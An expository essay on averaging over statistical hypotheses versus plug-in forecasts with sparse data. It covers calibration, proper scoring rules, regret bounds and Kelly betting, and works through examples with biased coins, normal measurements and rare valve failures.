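# Averaging over hypotheses when data are few: calibration, caution and hidden overconfidence

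## Hypotheses, mixtures and what it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible outcome is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Forecasters usually derive these probabilities from a hypothesis (statisticians more often call it a model), which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible observation. One hypothesis often fits much better than the others when data are plentiful, but several remain plausible when data are few. The forecaster can then make a plug-in prediction, which treats the best-fitting hypothesis as if it were certainly true, or use a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that several hypotheses give.

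Standard practice in statistics has long been to choose a single hypothesis. In their 1999 tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues objected that this ignores the uncertainty in the choice itself, so analysts become overconfident and take bigger risks than they realise. They proposed averaging over the hypotheses instead. How well this works depends on the hypotheses, their weights and the standard by which the forecast is judged.

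### A coin with three possible biases

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and a forecaster has no reason to favour any of the three. The forecaster therefore gives each hypothesis a prior weight (its probability before any data) of one third. The coin then lands heads three times in a row.

Bayes' rule converts prior weights into posterior weights, which are the probabilities of the hypotheses given the data. The forecaster multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products, here 0.215, so that the posterior weights sum to one.

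| Chance of heads | Prior weight | Probability of three heads | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.794 |

For the next toss, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.012 × 0.2 + 0.194 × 0.5 + 0.794 × 0.8, or about 0.73. The forecaster's predictive distribution is therefore about 0.73 for heads and 0.27 for tails. The plug-in prediction, which uses only the leading hypothesis, is 0.8 for heads. The raw frequency of heads is 1, which rules out tails after only three tosses.

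A mixture whose weights are posterior weights is called Bayesian model averaging. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes the general case, where each hypothesis may have unknown parameters and the forecaster first averages over those. The coin example doesn't need this step because each hypothesis is a single number. Weights can also come from other sources. A linear pool is any weighted arithmetic average of forecasts from separate sources. It behaves differently from Bayesian model averaging, and Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that pooling distinct calibrated forecasts tends to produce an underconfident one.

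If the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, as the forecaster assumes, then it is not 0.73. In what sense can 0.73 still be the right forecast?

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is usually defined in terms of frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, events he gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability he states. Similarly, 75% intervals should contain the true value 75% of the time.

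If we toss 10,000 coins, a third of each type, three times each, about 2,150 of them will show three heads. If we toss those once more, about 1,580 will land heads again, which is 73%. This matches the mixture's forecast, so the forecast is calibrated, although no individual coin has a 73% chance of heads.

The plug-in forecaster does worse. The best-fitting hypothesis is 0.8 after three heads, and also after two heads and a tail, although in that case it fits only slightly better than the fair coin (0.128 against 0.125 for any given order of the tosses). Half the coins in the bag therefore get a forecast of 0.8, but only about 66% of those land heads on the fourth toss. The forecaster is overconfident, meaning that its forecasts are more certain than the outcomes justify. Underconfidence is the opposite fault.

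The example does lean on the bag. Fill it mostly with fair coins, and the mixture's 0.73 becomes too high as well.

Calibration also depends on which forecasts are counted together. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of every coin in the bag will be calibrated. If she instead draws one coin and gives 0.5 for each of its next hundred tosses, without looking at the results, she probably won't be, since the coin may well land heads about 20 or 80 times. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) state more generally, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, that a forecaster without feedback on outcomes can expect to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events (events whose order makes no difference) only if she regards them as independent. Tosses of one coin of unknown bias are not independent in this sense, because each gives information about the rest.

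The standard check for yes-or-no events is the reliability diagram, which groups past forecasts by their stated probability and plots that probability (horizontal axis) against the share of events that happened (vertical axis). Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. For the bag of coins, the mixture gives four points, at 0.27, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.73, one for each possible number of heads in three tosses, and all four lie on the diagonal. The plug-in forecaster gives only two points, with an observed share of 0.34 when the forecast is 0.2 and 0.66 when it is 0.8. The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, as is generally the case for overconfident forecasts.

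Real forecasts take many different values, so the analyst has to group them into bins, and the number of bins is arbitrary. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) plots one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Beside these it shows an alternative that fits a never-decreasing curve to the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of bins.

Forecasts can be calibrated and still be of little use. A person who says 0.5 for every coin in the bag, whatever the first three tosses showed, is perfectly calibrated, since half of all tosses from the bag are heads. Dawid makes the same point about the weather: a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated, but his forecasts would not help anyone plan for a particular day. Both sets of forecasts lack sharpness, the concentration of probability on few outcomes.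 Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on the events. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

Their simulation shows that two calibrated forecasters can differ in precision. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and used it. The other ignored it and always issued the overall distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, as their 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% and 90.7% of rounds, respectively. But the first forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the second.

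Forecasts of quantities need a different check from forecasts of yes-or-no events. The probability integral transform (PIT) of a forecast is the probability it gave to a result no greater than the one that occurred. If a forecast gave a 30% chance of wind speeds up to 5 metres per second, and the speed was 5, the PIT value is 0.3. Over many calibrated forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

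A U-shaped histogram means that outcomes land in the tails of the forecasts too often, usually because the forecasts are too narrow, or overconfident. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope suggests bias. Gneiting and Ranjan illustrate the first two shapes with an outcome equal to a known quantity plus random noise of standard deviation 1. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.75 produce the U shape, and forecasts with 1.25 produce the hump. The 90% intervals of the narrow forecasts contain the outcome only about 78% of the time, and those of the wide forecasts about 96%.

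A flat histogram, however, proves little. Both forecasters in the simulation of Gneiting and colleagues produced one. A very nearly flat one came from a third forecaster, who chose at random each time between a forecast centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low and one that was too wide. All of the third forecaster's forecasts were wrong, but their errors cancelled out. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that for whole-number outcomes the plain PIT is uneven even when the forecasts are ideal. A randomised version fixes this. For yes-or-no events, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a flat histogram of that version is equivalent to calibration as the reliability diagram tests it.

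### Scoring a forecast with one number

Ranking forecasters requires a measure that rewards both calibration and sharpness. The log score is such a measure. It is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. If the coin lands heads on the fourth toss, the mixture's penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31 nats. The penalty is infinite if an event happens after being given a probability of zero, so the raw-frequency forecaster will incur an infinite penalty at the first tail.

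A forecaster also minimizes her expected log score penalty by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of heads is q but announces p. Her expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), whose only solution is p = q. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper", and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review a family of them in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. In the simulation with the hidden μ, the average penalty was 1.41 nats for the informed forecaster and 1.75 for the uninformed one, so the log score distinguishes the two forecasters where the PIT histogram did not.

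The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect from using one distribution when another is true. For a single toss with true chance q of heads and forecast p, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that swapping the two distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

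### How few data are "few"

The same quantity measures how fast evidence builds up. Each toss multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' posterior weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. If one hypothesis is true, the logarithm of its weight relative to the rival's grows by an average per toss equal to its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the rival. For a coin with chance 0.8 and a fair-coin rival, this is 0.19 nats per toss, so the true hypothesis typically takes about 24 tosses to go from equal weights to a ratio of 100 to 1.

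Now suppose the two hypotheses are 0.51 and 0.50, with 0.51 true. The divergence falls to 0.0002 nats, and reaching the same lead takes about 23,000 tosses. Ten thousand tosses would typically leave the odds at only seven to one. Data are therefore "sparse" when there are too few observations to separate the hypotheses being compared, even if there are thousands of them. The same data can be sparse for one comparison and ample for another. The three heads favor 0.8 over 0.2 by 64 to 1, but over 0.5 by only about 4 to 1.

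### When the truth is not on the list

So far we have assumed that one of the three hypotheses is true. Yao, following a classification by Bernardo and Smith, calls such problems "M-closed" and doubts that they are common outside computer simulations. If the coin's real chance of heads is 0.6, the set of hypotheses is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true process. Bayes' rule still applies in the same way and the weights still sum to one, but it is hard to interpret them as probabilities that each hypothesis is true. As tosses accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which here is 0.5, so the forecast probability of heads also approaches 0.5.

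A set of hypotheses can also be wrong in structure, which may be harder to notice. Dawid considers a forecaster who allows for every possible chance of heads but assumes the tosses are independent, when each result actually affects the next. Her forecasts settle on the long-run frequency of heads, so she passes an ordinary calibration check. The error shows up if she checks only the tosses that follow a head, where heads may come up more or less often than she predicts.

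A forecaster who suspects that her list of hypotheses is incomplete may want to err towards stating too much uncertainty. Such a forecast is conservative, but it can lead to less cautious actions. Suppose a ticket costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if the fourth toss is tails. The plug-in forecast gives tails a probability of 0.2, so the ticket is worth 20 cents and is a bad buy. The mixture gives a more conservative 0.27, which makes the ticket worth 27 cents, so a forecaster who uses the mixture and simply maximises expected winnings will buy it.

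## What spreading probability costs and what it protects against

After three heads, the leading hypothesis gives another head a probability of 0.8, and the mixture gives it 0.73. If 0.8 is correct, the expected log loss is 0.512 nats for the mixture and 0.500 for the leading hypothesis, so spreading probability adds 0.012 nats. If the coin is fair, the expected loss is 0.817 nats for the mixture and 0.916 for the leading hypothesis, so spreading probability reduces the loss by 0.099 nats, about eight times the increase in the other case.

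The difference arises because the log score penalty rises ever more steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome falls. The penalty is 0.309 nats for the mixture and 0.223 for the leader when heads comes up, and 1.326 and 1.609 when tails does. The mixture does 0.086 nats worse than the leader on a head and 0.284 better on a tail, so the leader does better on average only if the coin's chance of heads is above about 0.77. The raw-frequency forecaster has an infinite expected penalty under all three hypotheses.

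### A limit on the total cost

The forecaster also keeps learning, so spreading probability hurts her forecasts less as the tosses continue. If she starts with the prior weights and updates them by Bayes' rule after every toss, the product of the probabilities she gives to the outcomes that occur equals the probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence at the start. For three heads, she gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.62 and 0.694, and their product is 0.215. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, her total log score is minus the logarithm of that product.

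Write M(x) for the mixture's probability of a sequence x, and P(x) for the probability given by one of its hypotheses, with prior weight w. Then:

M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w)

The first line holds because M(x) is a sum of such products, one for each hypothesis, and none of them can be negative. The second follows from taking logarithms and reversing the sign. So the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

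With three equally weighted hypotheses, averaging loses at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, relative to the correct hypothesis over the entire run of tosses. A forecaster who commits to 0.8 when the coin is fair loses an expected 0.223 nats per toss by the same measure. Her expected total passes 1.10 nats at the fifth toss and reaches 22 after a hundred.

The mixture's exact shortfall is the logarithm of the factor by which the hypothesis's weight has grown. Three heads raise the weight of the 0.8 hypothesis from 0.333 to 0.794, a factor of 2.38, so the shortfall is 0.87 nats. A weight cannot grow beyond 1, which gives the same limit of ln(1/w). In this example the limit is 1.10 nats, and the shortfall reaches most of it within three tosses.

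### Universal prediction and expert advice

The argument applies to any list of hypotheses, including very long ones. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over computer programs, with less weight on longer programs. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, describes this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits with Occam's preference for simple ones. Leonid Levin later defined a closely related mixture over probability distributions that a computer can approximate.

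Hutter shows that if the true process is on the list with prior weight w, the mixture's expected total Kullback-Leibler divergence from it is at most ln(1/w). This also limits how often the forecasts can be far off. For the three-coin mixture, no more than 55 forecasts in an endless run of tosses should be wrong by over 0.1, on average. If a hypothesis's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest program, the divergence is at most about 69 nats for a true process with a 100-bit program. A computer can approximate the full mixture but can't calculate it exactly.

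A second line of work, prediction with expert advice, drops the assumption of a true process. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) dates it to the late 1980s. In each round, several experts announce forecasts, a learner announces her own, and then the outcome appears. The experts can be bookmakers, computer programs or anything else that produces forecasts. The learner's "regret" is her total penalty minus that of the best expert. Under the log score, a learner who starts with equal weights on K experts and updates them by Bayes' rule has a regret of at most ln K. The proof is the two lines above, with experts in place of hypotheses.

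### A bankroll split among hypotheses

A betting example illustrates the guarantee. Suppose three gamblers share $90 equally, and each believes a different one of the three hypotheses. On every toss, each gambler bets all his money, splitting it between heads and tails according to his probabilities, and a winning bet returns twice the stake. A gambler who gives heads a probability of 0.8 multiplies his money by 1.6 on heads and by 0.4 on tails.

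| Gambler's chance of heads | Start | After three heads | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $30 | $1.92 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | $30 | $30.00 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | $30 | $122.88 | 0.794 |

The three gamblers together hold $154.80, and each gambler's share of that total is the posterior weight on his hypothesis. If the whole $90 had gone to the one who believes 0.8, he would have $368.64, so splitting the bankroll left them with 42% of what the best choice would have produced. They can never have less than a third of the best choice's total, because the best gambler started with a third of the money. A factor of three in money is ln 3 nats in log score, so splitting lowers the log score by at most that much.

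This way of sizing bets goes back to John Kelly, who wrote in 1956 that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets" (quoted in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, 2019). A gambler who puts everything on one outcome is ruined the first time he is wrong. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) scores forecasts by simulated betting, and therefore keeps every forecast at least one in a million away from 0 and 1.

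The gamblers can also bet against each other. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that the market price is then the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by their wealth, and that each outcome updates their shares of the wealth according to Bayes' rule. The limit of ln(1/w) follows because no bettor can end up with more than all the money. The three also simulated 100 bettors with random, fixed beliefs. After 10 successes in 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who put the chance of success at about two thirds, so the market price had adjusted to the results through shifts in wealth alone.

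Many gamblers limit their risk by staking only part of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to averaging one's belief with the market price. If the price is 0.5, a bettor who thinks the probability is 0.8 and stakes half the recommended amount makes the same bet as one who thinks it is 0.65 and stakes the full amount.

Betting can also distinguish between forecasters whose average scores are equal. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, imagines two people who update their forecasts of a basketball game each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. These are the same four numbers in a different order, so their average log scores are identical. But if they start with $50 each and bet against each other after each update, Alice finishes with about $59 whoever wins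 the game, because Bob reaches each of her estimates a quarter after she does.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits a running total, so we can infer little from it about any one forecast. If the fourth toss is a tail, the mixture's penalty on that toss is 0.63 nats larger than the fair-coin hypothesis's. With few data and many hypotheses, the limit can be too loose to be useful. A million equally weighted hypotheses give a limit of 13.8 nats. Someone who forecasts 0.5 on every toss, and learns nothing, would take twenty tosses to accumulate that much penalty. A forecaster with ten observations and a million candidates needs some other reason to trust the average, such as confidence in her prior weights.

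The comparison is also only with the hypotheses on the list, so the mixture can come close to the best of them and still predict poorly. Hutter shows that if the truth is missing but some hypothesis stays within a total divergence c of it, the limit rises only to ln(1/w) + c. For repeated tosses, however, even a small error in the bias adds up. If the true chance is 0.6 and the nearest hypothesis is 0.5, that hypothesis loses an average of 0.02 nats on every toss.

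The guarantee also does not imply calibration. Suppose 90% of the coins in the bag are fair and 5% are of each biased type, but the forecaster still gives the three hypotheses equal weight. After three heads, she forecasts heads with probability 0.73, but only about 55% of those coins land heads on the next toss. The limit of 1.10 nats still holds for every coin, but she can lose up to that amount again on each new one, mostly in the early tosses. If she sees only four tosses of each coin, all her forecasts are for early tosses.

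Finally, the forecaster has to use the exact mixture, not an approximation. Li and Teng (2026) study this problem in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* because neural networks trained to predict sequences from many sources learn, at best, an approximation of the mixture. Suppose the approximation's expected total log score, over sequences drawn from the mixture, is worse than the mixture's by η. For a hypothesis of weight w, the worst-case total squared error then grows in proportion to η/w instead of log(1/w). If η is 0.01 bits and w is one in a million, η/w is 10,000 bits, while log(1/w) is about 20 bits.

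Li and Teng's construction replaces the forecasts that follow an opening that is rare under the mixture with fifty-fifty guesses. This barely changes the average score, because the opening seldom occurs. But if the true hypothesis always produces that opening, the forecaster makes every one of the bad guesses. Li and Teng also prove that the extra error, averaged over hypotheses drawn from the prior, is only of order η. The approximation is therefore safe when the true hypothesis is typical of the prior, but may be very poor when it is rare.

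### The same coin under other scores

All of this depends on the log score. A common alternative is the Brier score, which for a coin is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Another is plain accuracy: the forecaster names the likelier outcome, and only wrong calls count. The expected penalties for the fourth toss are:

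| Score | True chance of heads | Mixture (0.73) | Leader (0.8) | Raw frequency (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.500 | infinite |
| Log | 0.5 | 0.817 | 0.916 | infinite |
| Brier | 0.8 | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Brier | 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.340 | 0.500 |
| Wrong calls | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong calls | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mixture has much the same advantage over the leader under the Brier score as under the log score. When the coin is fair, it beats the leader by about eight times as much as it trails when 0.8 is right. The main difference is that the raw-frequency forecast still scores badly, but much less so than under the log score. Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish the three forecasts, because they all predict heads.

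A forecaster with little excess log score also has little excess Brier score, but the reverse need not hold. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that for yes-or-no events the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the excess log score) is at least the squared error of the forecast probability (the excess Brier score). They extend the result, up to a constant factor, to other smooth and convex proper scores. The reverse fails for the raw-frequency forecast, whose excess Brier score is only 0.04 when the true chance is 0.8, even though its excess log score is large.

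The guarantee against arbitrary sequences is harder to extend to the Brier score. Vovk and Zhdanov prove that a learner can keep her Brier regret within ln K, and that no lower bound can be guaranteed. To achieve this, she needs a special rule for combining the forecasts. If she takes their weighted average instead, the known bound is four times as large for two possible outcomes and more than five times as large for three.

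They tried both methods on bookmakers' odds, using 6,473 English football matches with eight bookmakers and 10,087 tennis matches with four. The special rule stayed close to the best bookmaker throughout, as the theorem requires. Plain averaging also stayed within ln K on the football data, but on the tennis data its largest shortfall was about twice that of the special rule and exceeded ln K. That is still a small loss over ten thousand matches, so I don't think this shows much practical advantage for the special rule.

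Scores that allow a fixed limit of this kind are called "mixable". They are the scores for which the learner can always find one forecast whose penalty, whatever happens, is no greater than a certain exponential average of the experts' penalties. Under the log score, the ordinary mixture's penalty equals this average exactly. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes mixability as the property that determines whether constant regret is achievable. For other bounded losses, the standard regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) sets out.

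This kind of guarantee is weaker when forecasts are scored by counting wrong calls. If the true process is on the list, Hutter's limit on the mixture's extra errors grows with the square root of the number of errors made by a forecaster who knows the true process. Suppose a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads. A forecaster who knows this will make about 200 errors in 1,000 tosses, and by Hutter's formula the three-coin mixture can be expected to make at most about 31 more. The limit is very loose in this easy case, because the mixture calls tails only when tails are ahead, which soon stops happening. If it settles ties at random, its expected number of extra errors is less than one.

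Averaging can perform badly when none of the hypotheses is true. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which the best available rule for sorting examples into two classes is wrong 20% of the time, while a Bayesian mixture of the rules is wrong about 36% of the time, however much data it receives. The log score guarantee still holds here, but it limits errors only weakly. When the mixture picks the wrong class, it has given the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least one bit. A rule with a known error rate of 20% has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per example, so the guarantee only prevents the mixture from being wrong more than 72% of the time in the long run.

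### When a sharp forecast is worth its risk

If the posterior weights are right, the mixture does at least as well on average as the leader under any proper score. After three heads, its expected advantage is about 0.013 nats. A forecaster might have other reasons to trust the leader. If she has ruled out a bias of 0.2, a forecast of 0.8 does better on average than one of 0.73 once she is more than about 89% sure that the coin's bias is 0.8. But then her weights should reflect that confidence, and a mixture with those weights would be closer to 0.8 and would again do at least as well as the leader on average.

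The choice between the two forecasts often makes no practical difference. A forecaster who acts when the chance of heads exceeds some threshold will do the same thing with either forecast, unless the threshold lies between 0.73 and 0.80. Tammet and colleagues use a known result that expresses proper scores as sums of losses over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights the thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. The log score therefore suits a forecaster who expects to act on very small probabilities, or who doesn't know which decisions her forecasts will serve. A sharp forecast is much less risky for someone with a single threshold near one half.

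The strategy of backing whichever expert has the smallest total penalty so far, called "follow the leader", can do badly over many rounds if the leader changes often. Suppose the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8, and the tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads. The two hypotheses are tied before each head, so the strategy assigns heads a probability of 0.5. Each head then puts 0.8 in the lead, so the strategy assigns heads a probability of 0.8 just before a tail. After 100 tosses, its total penalty is 115 nats, compared with 92 for the mixture and for each hypothesis.

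Following the leader can do very well when the data are steadier. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) bounds this strategy's regret by the number of times the lead changes between experts. It also develops a method that should never do much worse than following the leader, while keeping a square-root guarantee in the worst case. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, adds that the penalties should also vary within a small range. The log score has no upper limit, so it can break this condition even when the lead never changes.

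## Predicting from a few observations without picking a single best fit

With only a few observations, the best-fitting hypothesis can be far from the truth. Averaging helps most in this situation, provided that at least one hypothesis is close to the true process. The coin example had three hypotheses, but most practical problems have infinitely many, one for each value of an unknown parameter. The method is then the same, except that the forecaster replaces the weighted sum with an integral.

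### Three measurements

Suppose a forecaster measures a quantity three times, gets 9, 10 and 11, and wants an interval that has a 95% chance of containing the fourth measurement. She assumes that the measurements are independent and normally distributed, but doesn't know their mean or standard deviation. The sample mean is 10 and the sample standard deviation is 1. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the plug-in interval, which treats these estimates as the true values, runs from 8.04 to 11.96.

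Over many samples of three, intervals made this way contain the next value only about 77% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from estimating the standard deviation, and the rest comes from estimating the mean. If the forecaster knew the true standard deviation and had to estimate only the mean, her coverage would be about 91%. In 22% of samples of three, the sample standard deviation is less than half the true one, and the interval then has at most a 60% chance of containing the next value. Samples that overstate the standard deviation don't offset this, because widening an interval that already covers nearly everything adds little coverage.

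The sample standard deviation here divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, where n is the number of observations. The strictly best-fitting value divides by n instead, which makes it smaller and lowers coverage to 70%.

To average over the mean and standard deviation, the forecaster needs a prior. The standard choice treats all values of the mean and all values of the logarithm of the standard deviation as equally plausible. For any fixed standard deviation σ, the posterior distribution of the mean is normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance σ²/n. The next value varies around the mean with variance σ², so its distribution is normal with variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

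The forecaster then averages these normal distributions over the posterior distribution of σ. They all have the same centre but different widths, and the wide ones give the average heavier tails than any normal distribution has. The result is a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval is:

sample mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the sample standard deviation and t is the 97.5% point of the standard t distribution. With three observations, t is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends 4.97 sample standard deviations each way. For the measurements above, it runs from 5.03 to 14.97.

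This interval has exactly 95% coverage because the difference between the next value and the sample mean, divided by s√(1 + 1/n), follows the same t distribution whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. This forecaster needs only independent, normally distributed measurements to be calibrated, whereas the coin forecaster needed the right mix of coins in the bag.

The difference between the two methods shrinks quickly as observations accumulate:

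| Observations | Coverage of 95% plug-in interval | Half-width of averaged interval, in sample standard deviations | Excess log score, plug-in (nats) | Excess log score, averaged (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 15.6 | infinite | 0.68 |
| 3 | 77% | 4.97 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 5 | 85% | 3.04 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 94% | 2.08 | 0.037 | 0.034 |

The last two columns give the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of each forecast from the true distribution. For two or three observations, the plug-in figure is infinite, although the penalty on any one occasion is finite. The sample standard deviation is sometimes so close to zero that the next value falls extremely far into the tails of the forecast, and these rare penalties are large enough to make the average infinite.

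An interval 2.5 times as wide as the plug-in one may be too wide to use. The forecaster can justify narrowing it only if she knows something beyond the three measurements. If she knows from long experience with the instrument that the true standard deviation is 1, for example, her interval shrinks to 2.26 units each way.

### Why the averaged forecast has the lower expected penalty

In *Goodness of Prediction Fit* (1975), John Aitchison compared averaged and plug-in forecasts by their expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. He proved that the averaged forecast does at least as well as any other when the divergence is averaged over the possible parameter values.

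The proof is short. Write m for the mixture and suppose the forecaster announces some other distribution q. For each parameter value θ, she can work out the expected penalty of q if θ is true. She then averages these expected penalties using the posterior weights. But drawing θ from the posterior and then drawing the next observation from the distribution for θ is the same as drawing the observation from m. Therefore:

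average expected penalty of q = expected penalty of q when m is true

The log score is strictly proper, so q = m minimizes the right-hand side. Subtracting the penalty of someone who knows θ turns the penalties into divergences without changing the ranking.

The proof assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that the true parameter is drawn from the forecaster's prior. Even then, as in the coin example, the mixture predicts better only on average, and the plug-in forecast does better when the true parameter is close to the best-fitting value.

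The second assumption cannot hold for the standard prior on the normal distribution, because that prior has infinite total weight. But Aitchison also showed that, in the normal case, the averaged forecast has the smaller expected divergence for every true mean and standard deviation. The table's last two columns illustrate this result, since their figures don't depend on either parameter.

The averaged forecast is a t distribution. No plug-in rule can reproduce it, because the forecaster gets a normal distribution whatever mean and standard deviation she plugs in.

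### Events that have never happened

Averaging also gives an answer when an event has not yet occurred in any trial. Suppose a new type of valve has passed ten tests without failing. The best-fitting failure probability is the observed frequency, zero. A forecaster who plugs in that estimate would bet at any odds that the valve will pass the eleventh test.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule instead gives the event a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without it, or 1/12 for the valve. The rule follows from assuming that every failure probability p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The probability of n passes is then the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n passes followed by a failure is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(n + 2).

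After n passes and no failures, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next trial fails, or about 0.045 after ten passes. Its prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than Laplace's does. Both rules in effect add imaginary trials to the real ones. Laplace's adds one failure and one pass, and Krichevsky and Trofimov's adds half of each. Someone who knows that about one valve test in a thousand usually fails might add one failure and 999 passes.

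| Trials without the event | Raw frequency | Krichevsky-Trofimov | Laplace | One failure and 999 passes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.00099 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0098 | 0.00091 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00050 | 0.0010 | 0.00050 |

After ten trials, the nonzero answers differ by as much as a factor of 84. The absolute gaps shrink with more trials, but Laplace's answer stays nearly twice as large as Krichevsky and Trofimov's as long as no failure occurs. Ten passes rule out a high failure rate but barely help distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, so within that range the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

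The answer also depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. Suppose a die of unknown bias shows no six in ten throws. If she distinguishes only "six" and "not six", Laplace's rule gives the next six a probability of 1/12. If she lists all six faces and adds one imaginary throw of each, the probability is 1/16. Neither is close to 1/6, which most people would keep after such a short run because they start out confident that dice are fair.

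The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule limits the worst-case log loss over a long sequence, which is one reason to prefer it. The ln(1/w) limit on a mixture's total extra loss doesn't apply directly here, because no single value of p has any prior weight. Instead, the extra loss relative to the best fixed probability grows with the number of trials. For 100 trials without a failure, it is 4.62 nats under Laplace's rule and 2.88 under the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. If half the trials end in failure, Laplace's rule does slightly better, at 2.08 nats against 2.53. A forecaster who expects rare events should therefore lean towards the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule or, better, use a prior that reflects what she knows about the rate.

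### From parameters to whole models

So far the forecaster has been sure of the general form of her hypotheses and unsure only of the numbers. Draper (1995) separates a model into its structure, such as a particular form of dependence over time, and its parameters, which have meaning only within that structure. Once an analyst has chosen the structure, it is usually clear which parameters the model needs. The choice of structure is often much less clear, and the analyst can average over structures as well.

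Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two structures for the coin. In one, the coin is fair and there is nothing to estimate. In the other, its bias is unknown and every bias is equally plausible. The coin then lands heads three times. The probability of this result is 1/8 under the first structure and 1/4 under the second, where the forecaster averages over all possible biases. The posterior weights are therefore 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the coin of unknown bias. The probability that the next toss is heads is 0.5 under the first structure and 0.8 under the second, so the mixture gives 0.7.

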